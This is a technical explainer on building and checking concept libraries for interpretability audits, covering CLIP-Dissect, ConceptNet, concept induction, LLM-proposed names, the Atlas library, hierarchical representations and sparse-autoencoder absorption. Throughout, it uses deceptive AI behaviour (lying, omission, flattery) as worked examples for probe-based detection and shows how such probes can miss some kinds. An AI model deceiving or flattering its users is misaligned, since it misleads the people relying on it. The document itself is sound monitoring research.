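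The labels also depend on what CLIP learned. This helps when CLIP can link a unit to a concept that none of the test images show. Oikarinen and Weng's method gave the correct breed to 46 of 118 dog units using CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with no dogs in it. But an auditor who relies on such a label has no example to check it against. Oikarinen and Weng also expect the method to struggle with specialised subjects such as astronomical images. The method averages each unit's activation over the whole image, so it loses information about where the unit fired, which makes small local patterns harder to name. Oikarinen and Weng checked 500 random units themselves and judged the description a good match for 65.5%.

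### Querying ConceptNet for parts and properties

A knowledge graph can supply names related to a chosen target. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, use one to build concept bottleneck models, which are classifiers that first score a list of named concepts and then compute their answer from those scores alone. Their source is ConceptNet, an open knowledge graph of everyday facts. For each class, they collect everything linked to it by one of five relations:

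- *HasA*, for example that a cat has whiskers
- *IsA*, for example that a dog is an animal
- *PartOf*, which links a part to the whole it belongs to
- *HasProperty*, for qualities such as colour or shape
- *MadeOf*, for materials

For "bicycle", the corresponding queries might return pedals, vehicle, spokes, two-wheeled and metal. The queries for CIFAR-100's 100 classes, which include bicycle, produced 527 concepts. Those for the ten classes of the simpler CIFAR-10 produced 206.

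The method then needs a concept vector for each name. Normally this requires example images, but Yuksekgonul and colleagues can use CLIP's text vector for the name when the network under study is CLIP's own image encoder. If f(x) is the encoder's output for image x and cᵢ is the text vector for concept i, the concept's score is

scoreᵢ(x) = f(x) · cᵢ / ‖cᵢ‖²

For any other network, the text vector belongs to the wrong space, and the auditor still has to find examples.

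On CIFAR-100, a classifier that used only the ConceptNet scores was 60.0% accurate, compared with 52.0% for one that used 170 labelled concepts from Broden and 70.1% for the original model. The two concept classifiers differed in how their vectors were computed as well as in their concept names, so the better names may not explain the whole gain. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also raised accuracy from 60.0% to 69.1% with a hybrid that adds a second predictor using all the network's features. This nine-point difference is a rough measure of how much useful information the named concepts left out.

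Some concepts are missing because the database never contained them. ConceptNet works best with common single words, as Oikarinen, Das and colleagues (2023) found when they used it in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*. They had to split "great white shark" into "great", "white" and "shark" and look up each word separately. For 200 bird species with names like "Groove billed Ani", the model built from ConceptNet was correct 2.19% of the time, compared with 74.31% for the model built from a language model's list. On four other datasets with more ordinary names, the two sources gave accuracies within 1.5 percentage points of each other.

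Using only the five relations above also excludes what ConceptNet records about where people find things, what they use them for and what things can do. A classifier that recognises bicycles partly from cycle lanes or riders' helmets would rely on concepts that the queries do not target. *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) starts from the same five relations and a general concept library, then looks for missing concepts among the nouns and adjectives in CLIP's training text. This helps with facts that nobody entered in ConceptNet, but splitting the text into single words again loses combinations of words.

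### Labelling units with a Wikipedia hierarchy

ConceptNet supplies a list of concept names before anyone looks at the network, whereas concept induction starts from the network's activations and searches a hierarchy of classes for one that explains them. In *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction*, Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) applied it to individual units, with about 2 million classes from Wikipedia's category system. Their 2024 paper repeats the method and compares it with CLIP-Dissect and GPT-4.

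The network is a ResNet that sorts photographs into ten kinds of scene, such as bathroom, kitchen and street. Dalal and colleagues ran 1,370 images from ADE20K through the network and studied a late layer of 64 units. An image is a positive example for a unit if it activates the unit to at least 80% of the unit's maximum, and a negative example if it activates the unit to at most 20% of that maximum. The program ECII then searches for a class or combination of classes that contains the positives and excludes the negatives. It uses formal logic, so people can trace why an image belongs to a class. If some positives show bicycles and others show buses, for example, the program can use the hierarchy to consider a broader class such as "vehicle".

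The method connects the photographs to the hierarchy through ADE20K's existing object labels. An image with a labelled door becomes a member of the Wikipedia class "door" if the two names match exactly. The method therefore needs images labelled with object names, but not object outlines. The program can use only the classes that match a labelled object and the broader classes above them, so the figure of 2 million is a poor guide to how many different labels a unit could receive.

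ECII ranks candidate classes by the share of examples they sort correctly:

score = (positives inside the class + negatives outside it) / all examples

Suppose a unit has 10 positive and 90 negative images. Bicycles appear in 8 of the positives and 5 of the negatives, so "bicycle" scores (8 + 85)/100, or 0.93. But a class that appears in none of the images still scores 0.90, because it correctly excludes all 90 negatives. The best labels in the 2024 paper all scored above 0.96, yet many of them failed on new images.

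### Confirming the labels on new images

To confirm a label, Dalal and colleagues search for it on Google Images and run most of the results through the network. They accept the label if at least 80% of these images activate the unit. ECII proposed the label "crosswalk" for one unit, and 165 of the 186 crosswalk images in this test (88.7%) activated it. Only 28.9% of the images retrieved for other labels did so. The researchers kept another 47 crosswalk images for a statistical test, which compares how strongly the unit responds to crosswalks with how strongly it responds to everything else.

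A unit that responds to almost any image can pass the 80% rule, because the rule doesn't measure how often the unit responds to images that don't match its label. The label "building" passed with 89% of building images, but 72% of other images also activated the unit. Weak activations also seem to count. A unit labelled "shower stall AND cistern" responded to 54% of unrelated images, but their median activation was only 0.32, compared with 5.34 for matching images. The statistical test is more informative because it accounts for such differences.

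Concept induction produced confirmed labels for 20 of the 50 units that fired at all, and all of these except "Building" also passed the statistical test. All 8 of CLIP-Dissect's confirmed labels passed, as did 25 of GPT-4's 27. The paper counts distinct labels, and reports 19 for concept induction, 5 for CLIP-Dissect and 12 for GPT-4. But its tables list 18, 5 and 14, though some of GPT-4's are near-duplicates, such as "Kitchen" and "Kitchen Scene".

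GPT-4 received the names of the objects in the positive and negative images and was prompted to name what distinguished the two groups. It labelled more units than concept induction, but mostly with the names of the scenes the network was trained to recognise. GPT-4 labelled one unit "Bathroom", while concept induction labelled it "shower stall AND cistern". Both labels passed, but the concept induction label gives an auditor a better idea of what the unit responds to.

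Only GPT-4 succeeded on unit 39. It proposed "Bicycle", and 82.7% of new bicycle images activated the unit, compared with 46.3% of other images. Concept induction proposed "side rail", but side rail images activated the unit about as often as other images did (35.8% against 34.7%). CLIP-Dissect missed "bicycle", although it is a common word, and proposed "restaurants". Restaurant images activated the unit less often than other images did. Even "Bicycle" is an incomplete description, because the unit also responds to nearly half of all unrelated images.

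A name that fails for one unit may still be useful in a library. Dalal and colleagues also trained probes on all 64 units, and their linear probe for "side rail" classified 90.5% of test images correctly. Linear probes averaged 91.5% accuracy across the 69 concepts that concept induction suggested, including the unconfirmed ones. This agrees with Fong and Vedaldi's finding that networks often spread a concept over several units.

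Because the hierarchy consists mainly of things, concept induction is of little use for properties without a labelled object, such as blur, dim light or a sense of speed. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) addresses part of this problem by describing image patches with measured quantities instead of object names. It also applies the method at three depths of the network, while the earlier work examined only one layer.

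### Asking a language model for names

Language models can suggest concept names for almost any target, including the rare bird species that ConceptNet lacks. Oikarinen and colleagues gave GPT-3 three prompts for each class. For "bicycle", they asked for the most important features for recognising one, the things most commonly seen around one, and the broader categories it belongs to. Each prompt included two worked examples. They ran every prompt twice and combined the answers because GPT-3's output varies from run to run.

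The second prompt covers an object's surroundings, which makes up for one weakness of the ConceptNet queries. For a bicycle, it could plausibly return a helmet, a bike rack or a road, none of which is a part or property of the bicycle. But the combined answers contain many duplicates and unhelpful phrases, so Oikarinen and colleagues apply five filters. For CIFAR-10, the filters reduced the list from 177 names to 142.

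| Filter | Rule | Examples removed | Names left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Remove names longer than 30 characters | "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" | 174 |
| Similarity to a class | Remove if similarity to a class name exceeds 0.85 | "a car", "vehicle", "animal" | 164 |
| Similarity to another concept | Remove if similarity to a name already on the list exceeds 0.9 | "4 wheels", "a gasoline station" | 154 |
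| Presence in the images | Remove if CLIP's scores on the five best-matching images average below a cut-off | "legs", "passengers", "a mechanic" | 147 |
| Accuracy of the learned concept | Remove if the trained score matches CLIP's too poorly | "a wheel", "a house", "a crew" | 142 |

A possible list for "bicycle" shows how the filters work. "A metal frame connecting two wheels" is too long, "a bike" is probably too similar to the class name, and "2 wheels" duplicates "two wheels". "A bell" might fail the fourth filter because a bicycle bell is nearly invisible in CIFAR-100's tiny images. "Pedals", "handlebars" and "a helmet" could remain.

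These filters suit explanations of a classifier better than a general audit. Removing class names makes sense when explaining a prediction, because "this is a bicycle because it is a bicycle" explains nothing. But the same rule removed "animal" and "vehicle", which an auditor may well want to test. The fourth filter removed "legs" from a dataset full of dogs, horses and deer, so a low CLIP score is weak evidence that a concept is absent. An auditor would do better to set such names aside for another check than to delete them.

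The cut-offs also depend on the subject. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adapts the filters to chest X-rays and allows names of up to 50 characters. It replaces CLIP with a version trained on medical images and lowers the presence cut-off to 0.2, from the 0.25 to 0.28 that Oikarinen and colleagues used. *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (2026) keeps the 30-character limit and the first two prompts, but has GPT-4 write separate lists for broad and narrow classes.

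### What prompted lists leave out

A bottleneck model's accuracy is a poor guide to the quality of its concept list. On CIFAR-10, Oikarinen and colleagues' model was 86.26% accurate with all the filters and 86.56% accurate with none, even though the three most influential names for the class "automobile" without filters were "cars", "car" and "a car". On ImageNet, the filters cut the list from 9,087 names to 4,380, but removing any one filter changed accuracy by at most one percentage point.

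Generating the list again can also change the explanations while barely changing the accuracy. Running the whole process a second time for ImageNet gave 4,380 concepts and 71.89% accuracy, compared with 4,523 concepts and 71.95% the first time. But the two models relied on noticeably different concepts for some of the same images. An auditor should therefore keep the list fixed across model releases, as with the example sets.

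Prompts about the most important features and the most common surroundings tend to produce a typical bicycle, with two wheels and a rider on a road. They are less likely to produce the accidental patterns that audits often look for, such as a watermark or a particular kind of pavement. Asking for unusual examples may help, but only if someone thinks to do it. Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-3 sometimes fails to name important concepts, and recommend working with a human expert. They also found errors that seemed to come from missing concepts, for example in distinguishing snake or spider species whose patterns are hard to describe.

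Prompts about recognising an object also miss its invisible properties. A bicycle may be stolen, borrowed or too expensive for its owner, but prompts about how to recognise one don't call for these properties. If a language model did list them, a filter based on CLIP could well remove their names. This may not matter for a classifier of photographs, but an audit of a language model often concerns properties with no visual form, and behaviours such as flattery or deception. The prompts then have to be about what a model might do in a conversation, and the presence check has to use texts instead of images.

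### Checking a finished list

One way to avoid stereotyped suggestions is to show the language model the data first. *Intervenable Concept Dynamics for Video Activity Forecasting* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) does this for a system that predicts what people will do next in videos of cooking and coffee making. Qwen3.5-27B, which accepts images, receives four frames from each of 24 video segments, without the activity labels, and describes the visible objects and actions. It then proposes 80 concept names of one to three words and must cite the frames that support each one.

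For each proposal, a search finds up to six similar segments from different videos. The model checks these segments, and the name stays only if at least two show the concept. The process repeats until the list has 128 names or 12 rounds have passed. This method is more likely to find unexpected objects than a prompt containing only a class name, but it can still miss anything the model fails to detect in the frames.

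Knab and colleagues also used four automatic checks to audit the finished lists for three video collections. The table shows how many names out of 128 each check flagged.

| Check | BARISTA | Breakfast | MPII Cooking 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate names | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Almost never or almost always active | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Words shared with a target label | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Meaning possibly ambiguous or too close to a target label | 10 | 2 | 7 |

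The duplicate check standardises the names and then compares their text, so it would catch "Bicycle" and "bicycle" but miss "bicycle" and "bike". Knab and colleagues had already removed names with very similar text vectors while building the lists. Without that step, an audit could report one finding twice and make it look better supported than it is.

If a concept is active on nearly every input, or on almost none, a probe has too few contrasting examples to learn it. In a library of street photographs, "outdoors" might be active in almost every image and "unicycle" in almost none. Deleting both would be reasonable when building a predictor, but an auditor may care about a concept because it is rare and dangerous. In that case, it is better to collect more examples.

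The last two checks detect leaked target labels, which are concepts that restate the answer the model is supposed to give. In an audit of a bicycle classifier, "parked bicycle" would fail the first check because it shares a word with the target. "Pedal-powered two-wheeler" shares no words with the target, so only the second check, which compares meanings, can detect it. A high score for either concept would show little more than that the classifier had recognised a bicycle. A person still has to decide what to do with the flagged names, because the second check also flags names for ambiguity.

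Replacing a list that passes all four checks with another list can leave accuracy almost unchanged. When Knab and colleagues replaced their three specific lists with one general list of 128 concepts, accuracy in recognising the current activity changed by at most 2.5 percentage points. They kept the specific lists because users have to read and edit the concepts.

The checks also don't establish that the scores measure what the names describe. For 300 video segments, the researchers asked another model, Gemma-3-27B, whether certain concepts were visible. The concept scores agreed only weakly with its answers, with AUROCs of 0.53 for BARISTA, 0.64 for Breakfast and 0.58 for MPII Cooking 2, where 0.5 is guessing. Some of the disagreement may come from Gemma's errors. On a smaller set of 240 cases that one of the researchers labelled by hand, the concept scores reached 0.75 and Gemma reached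 0.69.

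## Deciding how broad or narrow each concept should be

A list of names can pass every check and still divide its subject unhelpfully. An auditor concerned about deception could write a single entry for "deception", or separate entries for lying, leaving out important facts, and insincere flattery. A concept's breadth, or abstraction level, affects what its probe detects and how many examples it needs.

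### What a probe gains and loses at each level

A broad entry such as "deception" needs one example set and gives one score. Its probe may also catch kinds of deception missing from the examples, if the model represents them in a similar way. But the probe learns mostly from whichever kind is most common in the examples. Suppose a toy model computes two numbers per answer, with lies at (4, 0), omissions at (0, 4) and honest answers at (0, 0). If the "deception" set has 90 lies and 10 omissions, the difference-in-means vector is (3.6, 0.4). Taking the dot product with this vector gives lies a score of 14.4, omissions 1.6 and honest answers 0. A threshold halfway between the average scores of the deceptive and honest answers is about 6.6, so the probe catches every lie and misses every omission.

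This would be hard to notice on a test set with the same mixture, because the probe catches 90% of the positives and has no false alarms. With 50 examples each of lies and omissions, the vector is (2, 2), both kinds score 8, and the probe catches both.

Narrow entries avoid this problem and let the auditor identify which kind of deception occurred. But each needs its own examples, and the false alarms add up. If three probes each fire on 2% of honest answers and their errors are independent, at least one fires on 5.9% of honest answers. With 30 such probes, that rises to 45%. Narrow entries can also miss some deception. For example, an answer that is literally true but phrased to mislead may not count as a lie, an omission or flattery.

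An auditor can weigh these trade-offs by hand for a few behaviours, but a library with tens of thousands of entries needs an automatic procedure.

### Tagging 44 million pieces of text

Monson, Azim and Adebayo (2025) describe in *Atlas* how they built a library of about 33,000 concepts from the kind of text that language models train on. They work at Guide Labs, which develops language models whose internal representations people can inspect. They built the library mainly to train such a model, but they also list auditing among its uses.

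Monson and colleagues started with 6.6 million documents, roughly a million from each of six categories, including web pages, code, mathematics and scientific writing. A program joined consecutive sentences into chunks of about 150 tokens, or 256 for mathematics and code, which gave 44 million chunks. They kept the chunks short because a model that tags a whole document tends to summarise it and skip the details.

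Mistral Small 3.1, an open language model with 24 billion parameters, then tagged every chunk in four to six fields, depending on the type of text. For a web page, the fields were main topic, purpose, tone and minor topics. Within each field, the tags ran from broad to narrow. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), a longer report by the Guide Labs team, gives the example of a passage about rare Pokémon. The passage's main tags were "gaming", "mechanics", "video-games", "Pokemon" and "shiny-mechanics", so a single chunk supplied candidate concepts at several levels of abstraction.

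This step produced nearly 500 million tags, of which 14 million were unique and about 1 million appeared more than 15 times. Monson and colleagues preferred too many tags to too few, since later steps can merge duplicates but cannot recover a concept missing from the tags. Auditors therefore can't rely on the library to cover concepts that the tagging model missed. If Mistral rarely tagged passages as "evasive", for instance, the later steps had little material to form that concept.

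### Choosing the number of clusters

The next step was to group tags with similar meanings, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog". A text-embedding model turned each unique tag into a vector of 768 numbers, with similar tags close together. Monson and colleagues grouped these vectors with k-means, a standard clustering method. It starts with k centres, assigns every vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats. The aim is to minimise

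Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − μ(i)‖²

where xᵢ is the vector of tag i and μ(i) is the centre of its cluster.

The user has to choose k, the number of clusters, which determines how broad a typical concept is. With 14 million tags, 100 clusters would hold an average of 140,000 tags each, so most of medicine could fall into one group. With 100,000 clusters, the average is 140 tags, and closely related ideas may end up in different groups. Monson and colleagues tried nine values of k, from 100 to 100,000.

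Two common measures of cluster quality gave conflicting results about the best number of clusters, k. The silhouette score, which compares a tag's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the next nearest cluster, peaked at a small k. The Davies–Bouldin index, which compares the spread of clusters with the distances between them, kept improving as k grew. The researchers therefore had Mistral read samples of ten tags and score how well they belonged together, from 1 to 10. The scores rose with k and levelled off at around 60,000 to 80,000 clusters, so the researchers chose 80,000.

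They also used these scores to remove bad clusters. For each cluster, Mistral scored tags from the core, tags from the edge and tags chosen at random. A cluster stayed only if the core scored at least 9, the random tags at least 8 and the edge at least 7. One cluster in the longer report's illustration scored 3.1. It contained "karrablast", "karol", "kadare" and "kalendar", which look alike but have nothing else in common. The thresholds removed 17,443 clusters and left 62,557.

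Mistral Small proposed the tags, judged the clusters and later named them, so if it handles a distinction badly, all three steps could miss the error. The filter may also have removed some useful concepts, because the model can mistake a real but unusual idea for an incoherent one.

### Merging clusters into concepts

Mistral read 50 to 100 tags from each surviving cluster and wrote a name of one to six words and a one-sentence description. Many of the results overlapped, so the researchers merged them:

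1. Turn each name and description into a vector with a second embedding model.
2. Link each concept to those of its 20 nearest neighbours with a cosine similarity above 0.85.
3. Divide the resulting network into groups of closely linked concepts with the Louvain method, a standard algorithm for finding communities in networks.
4. Have a language model write one new name and description for each group.
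5. Repeat with the merged concepts.

The first pass left about 39,000 concepts, and after two or three passes about 33,000 remained. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes a more gradual version, with thresholds of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 in successive passes.

Two concepts in the same group can be less similar than the 0.85 threshold. If A and B have a similarity of 0.85, and so do B and C, the similarity of A and C can be as low as 2 × 0.85² − 1, or 0.445. The Louvain method favours groups with many internal links, which makes such chains less likely but still possible.

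Merging can also remove a distinction that an auditor needs. In the longer report's example, "Machine Learning Foundations" and "Applied Machine Learning" become "Machine Learning Methods & Applications". That merge is harmless in most audits, but an entry that combined "medical advice" with "medical research" would be useless for checking whether a model gives medical advice.

Mapping a tag to a concept can broaden or narrow its meaning. In Monson and colleagues' example of a passage on the motion of moons, "icy-satellites" becomes the broader "Planetary moons", while "celestial-bodies" becomes the narrower "Solar system objects". Auditors should therefore read the tags behind an entry as well as its name to know what it covers.

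### Why the library is finest in science

Monson and colleagues sorted the resulting concepts by the US Library of Congress subject classification. Science accounts for 38% of them, technology and the social sciences for 15% each, and medicine for 8%. Analysis, geometry and algebra together have more than 3,700 concepts.

Guide Labs attributes this distribution to the training text rather than to a decision about which subjects matter. But the sample contained roughly equal numbers of documents from each category, so mathematics and scientific writing had a large share by design. K-means also tends to place more centres where there are more distinct tags, so subjects with a rich technical vocabulary get many narrow concepts, while subjects the sample rarely discusses get a few broad ones.

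Behaviours of AI systems are an extreme case. Only 8 of the library's 33,732 labels are in its category for alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what people want. Another 80 describe tone, and 38 describe references to demographic groups. The researchers wrote short lists of these labels in advance because the clustering produced only topics and other content. Although Atlas has labels for many branches of algebra, an auditor would probably have to write new ones to distinguish lying from flattery.

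### Learning from positive and unlabelled examples

The tags covered only the sample, but Guide Labs wanted to label a corpus of 1.5 trillion tokens, so it trained a smaller model, called an annotator, to predict which concepts apply to a chunk. The annotator turns the chunk into a vector and compares it with a vector for each content concept.

The training data had labels for the concepts that Mistral's tags supported, but no confirmed negatives. A passage with ten labels leaves more than 33,000 concepts unlabelled, and some of those probably apply too. Treating them all as negatives would train the annotator to reject concepts that apply. Positive-unlabelled learning avoids this by estimating how many of the unlabelled examples are positives.

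Atlas combines an ordinary loss on the labelled concepts with a non-negative positive-unlabelled loss. In its standard form, the second loss is

π · L⁺(positives) + max(0, L⁻(unlabelled) − π · L⁻(positives))

Here π is the estimated share of all chunks that contain the concept. L⁺ is the average penalty when the correct answer is "present", and L⁻ is the average penalty when it is "absent". Suppose 2% of chunks contain a concept. Treating every unlabelled chunk as a negative gives an average penalty of 0.10, and treating the known positives as negatives gives an average of 3. The hidden positives should account for 0.02 × 3, or 0.06, of the 0.10, so only the remaining 0.04 counts against the annotator. The max keeps this estimate from falling below zero, which could otherwise happen if the annotator memorises the labelled positives.

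Missing labels also distort the evaluation. Suppose the annotator assigns a concept to 100 chunks, of which 60 have the label, 30 contain the concept but lack the label, and 10 don't contain it. The annotator's precision is 60% when measured against the labels, but 90% of its predictions are actually correct. For the same reason, an auditor can't compute a probe's false positive rate from Atlas labels alone. Someone must first confirm that the chunks without the label don't contain the concept.

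### What the 97% success rate measures

Monson and colleagues report that about 97% of the annotator's predictions were successful. Raters and language-model judges scored each concept's relevance to its chunk from 1 to 5, and a prediction counted as successful if it scored at least 2, meaning the concept was at least minimally present. A passage about a *Pokémon* episode in which the characters go fishing could well score 2 for "fishing techniques", but it would be a poor example for training a probe.

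The figure also comes from the 2.3 million chunks used to train the annotator. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives results for about 597,000 chunks held back from training. A language model scored 4.93 million predictions on those chunks, and they averaged 2.94, compared with 3.50 for the concepts that came directly from Mistral's tags. In 95.5% of the chunks, the concepts' scores averaged at least 2, but a chunk with scores of 1, 1, 1 and 5 also meets that standard.

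Guide Labs built the library and ran these evaluations itself. Human raters checked small samples of 50 chunks at the tagging and clustering stages and gave scores about 0.4 points higher than the language model's, so the model doesn't seem to have been too generous. However, the permissive pass mark makes the success rate look better than the average scores do. None of these scores account for concepts that the annotator missed.

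The team ran a separate study of whether people recognise the concepts. Nine annotators took part, and typically three of them judged each of 100 concepts. For each concept, they received a list of words that were unusually common in its chunks, ranked by

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

If "orbit" appears in 20% of a concept's chunks and 0.5% of all chunks, its lift is 40. The annotators wrote a name for each list and rated whether the words formed a recognisable concept. They said yes in 55% of cases, were unsure in 27%, and found the words incoherent in 17%.

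Eight annotators then rated several possible names for 34 of these concepts, without knowing where the names came from. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports that the Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5 and the names written by people averaged 3.50. Names of different concepts with similar text vectors averaged 2.72, and names of concepts nearby in the subject classification averaged 2.08. This is good evidence that the names fit and that people can tell most entries from their neighbours, although 34 concepts are a tiny sample of 33,000.

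### What Guide Labs trained on the library

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) presents a language model with 8 billion parameters that learned the Atlas concepts during training. Before it predicts the next words, it rewrites its internal state h as

h = Σ kᵢKᵢ + Σ uⱼUⱼ + ε

The first sum covers about 33,000 known concepts from Atlas, and kᵢ and Kᵢ are the strength and vector of concept i. The second covers about 100,000 concepts that the model learned without labels, and ε is the remainder. Guide Labs reports an AUROC of 0.962 for detecting known concepts in new text. If the labels for this test came from the Atlas annotator, as they did for the training text, the score partly measures how well the model reproduces the annotator's errors.

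The two sums together account for more than 84% of the model's token predictions. This figure combines Atlas concepts with unlabelled ones, so it doesn't show how much of the model the library explains. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that the concepts formed without labels include British spelling, typing errors and broken characters. Tags for topic, purpose and tone could easily miss these features of how a text is written.

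Guide Labs has built a second library from educational web pages. *The FineWeb Concept Atlas* (Monson, 2026) reports 16,790 concepts and an average of nearly 15 labels per chunk. Some entries are too broad to be much use in an audit. "Matter-of-fact" applies to 83.6% of the chunks, so a probe that always outputs "yes" would be right 83.6% of the time. "Informational" applies to 79.8%, and about 95% of those chunks are also "matter-of-fact", so the two entries nearly duplicate each other.

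"Christianity" and "Religion" appear together in about 2.2 million chunks, but for a different reason. Christianity is a religion, so the narrower label always implies the broader one. The library should record Christianity as a kind of religion, because merging the two labels would lose information and treating them as unrelated would make every mention of Christianity look like two findings.

### How models represent broader and narrower concepts

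Researchers have studied whether language models represent relations between broader and narrower concepts. Several use WordNet, a database of English words that links each noun to a more general one. For example, the links lead from "owl" up through "bird" and "animal" to "organism".

Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, estimated vectors for more than 900 WordNet concepts in the Gemma and LLaMA-3 models. They found that the vector for a narrow concept is roughly the vector for the broader one plus a refinement at right angles to it. In symbols,

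v(animal) · (v(mammal) − v(animal)) ≈ 0

Suppose "animal" is (2, 0), "mammal" is (2, 1), "bird" is (2, −1), and plants are at (0, 0). The difference between "mammal" and "animal" is (0, 1), which is at right angles to the "animal" vector. A difference-in-means probe for mammals trained only against plants has the vector (2, 1). Mammals score 5 and plants 0, so the halfway threshold is 2.5. But birds score 3, so the probe fires on them too and in effect detects animals. If half of the negatives are birds, the vector becomes (1, 1.5). Mammals then score 3.5, birds 0.5 and plants 0. The threshold is about 1.9, so the probe rejects both birds and plants.

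The right angles are weaker evidence for a built-in hierarchy than they may appear. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that the same pattern occurs almost everywhere, including where no hierarchy exists. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, explain it with word statistics alone. They measure how much more often two words appear near each other than chance would predict, and find that this falls off roughly exponentially with distance in WordNet:

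f(d) = 1.967 · exp(−1.235 d)

In the example, "bird" and "animal" are one step apart and get a value of 0.57. "Bird" and "fish" are two steps apart, through "animal", and get 0.17. "Bird" and "flower" are four steps apart and get 0.01.

Nava and Wyart prove that such a pattern makes the vectors separate the broadest groups first in an ideal tree that splits in two at every branching point. In their example, one of the main directions of variation splits plants from animals, and the next two split birds from fish and flowers from trees. They found much the same order in word2vec, a simple method that learns word vectors from co-occurrence, and in the vectors Gemma 2B uses to score possible next words.

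Broad groups differ along the directions where the vectors vary most, and narrow groups differ along directions where they vary less, so probes for narrow concepts probably need more examples, and negative examples that are closer to the concept. Small or partly trained models may also lack some narrow distinctions. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) finds that language models learn broad categories of meaning before narrow ones.

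Gemma's output vectors represent single words without context. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, looked at the layers in between, where models also represent names of several words. For each step up a hierarchy, they fitted a linear map that takes the activations of a narrow item to those of the broader one:

R(s) = Ws + b

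Running the map backwards gives a direction for each broader concept, and the method assigns an item to the concept whose direction fits best. The researchers tested the method on branches of each hierarchy kept out of training, using only facts the model got right in a multiple-choice quiz. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was 93% for types of organisation, 89% for people's occupations, 72% for organisms, 68% for places and 52% for research topics.

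The method could be right at one level and wrong at another. It correctly assigned "dolphin" to Cetacea, the group of whales and dolphins, but chose fish instead of mammals at the next level up. It placed the Chinese city of Leping in the wrong country, India, but in the right region, Eastern Asia. An auditor therefore can't assume that a probe that works for a narrow concept also works for a broader one, or the reverse.

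Sakata and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these directions. Subtracting the "baseball player" direction from the activations for Hank Aaron and adding the "soccer player" direction changed the model's answer to match, but a similar edit failed to make the model treat LeBron James as a tennis player. Such edits succeeded in 67% of cases for places and 35% for research topics. These results concern concepts like birds and cities, and models may not arrange lying and flattery under deception in the same way.

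### Feature splitting and absorption in sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder finds its features without a list of names, but the number of features still affects how broad or narrow each one is, much as k does for clusters in k-means. As an autoencoder grows, a feature for mathematics may split into features for algebra and geometry.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied feature splitting using a property that is easy to check, the first letter of a word. In one autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, they found two features for the letter L, one that fired on words starting with a lowercase "l" and another that fired on words starting with a capital "L". To detect these splits, they trained a probe on the single best feature, then on the best two, and looked for a clear jump in its F1 score. This kind of splitting does little harm, since an auditor who finds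 both features can combine them.

Absorption is harder to notice. Another autoencoder for the same model had a feature that fired on most words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but not on "short". A separate feature for the word "short" fired instead. Its cosine similarity to a linear probe for "starts with S" was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main feature's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount in the probe's direction.

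To confirm this, Chanin and colleagues switched off the "short" feature and found a large effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter. After they removed the "starts with S" direction from the feature, switching the feature off had no significant effect. The first-letter information was therefore still present, but in a feature that an auditor would describe only as "short".

The cause is the penalty that keeps the number of active features small. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are directions of length 1 at right angles, and the word "short" contains both at strength 1. With a separate feature for each direction, the penalty is 1 + 1, or 2. A single feature that points along their sum can represent the word exactly at strength √2, which lowers the penalty to about 1.41. Every "short" starts with S, so the "starts with S" feature can stay inactive on that word without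 making the reconstruction less accurate.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect in a toy autoencoder with four features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. They then changed the data so that feature 1, present in 5% of inputs, occurred only together with feature 0, present in 25%. The autoencoder's unit for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, so it missed a fifth of the inputs containing feature 0. The researchers found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and changing the size or the penalty did not fix it.

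An autoencoder feature described as "deception" could fail to activate on flattery because a narrower feature has absorbed that case. In Chanin and colleagues' tests, no autoencoder feature performed as well as the linear probes. A probe trained to detect words that start with S has an advantage because every such word in its training examples is labelled as a positive, including "short". But this advantage extends only to the subtypes that the examples include.

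### A procedure for choosing levels

The following steps let a library keep several levels without treating them as unrelated:

1. Start with the broad concept and list the subtypes that would lead to different conclusions or remedies.
2. Link each subtype to its parent. A positive example of lying is then also a positive example of deception. An example labelled only "deception" counts as unlabelled for lying, not as a negative.
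3. Train the parent's probe on similar numbers of examples of each subtype, and label every example with its subtype.
4. Measure the share of positives that the parent's probe catches separately for each subtype.
5. If the probe fails on one subtype, give that subtype its own entry and keep the parent.
6. Train and test each subtype against its siblings as well as against unrelated examples.

If a "deception" probe catches 95% of lies, 88% of flattering answers and 35% of omissions, omission needs its own entry and probe. The auditor can then count an answer as deceptive if either probe fires, after checking how many false alarms the two produce together. Lying and flattery can stay under the "deception" entry unless the auditor needs to tell them apart.

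Step 4 needs enough examples to be reliable. If the probe detects 7 of 10 omissions, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 35% to 93%, which is too wide to decide whether to split the entry. If it detects 70 of 100, the interval is about 60% to 79%.

In step 6, an AUROC near 0.5 between lying and flattery means the probe cannot separate them in this model, even if it separates both from honest answers. The audit should then report only "deception" for those cases. Keeping both example sets is better than merging them permanently, because another model may represent the difference. Atlas merges concepts whose descriptions have similar text embeddings, but this similarity may not match the distinctions in the model under audit.

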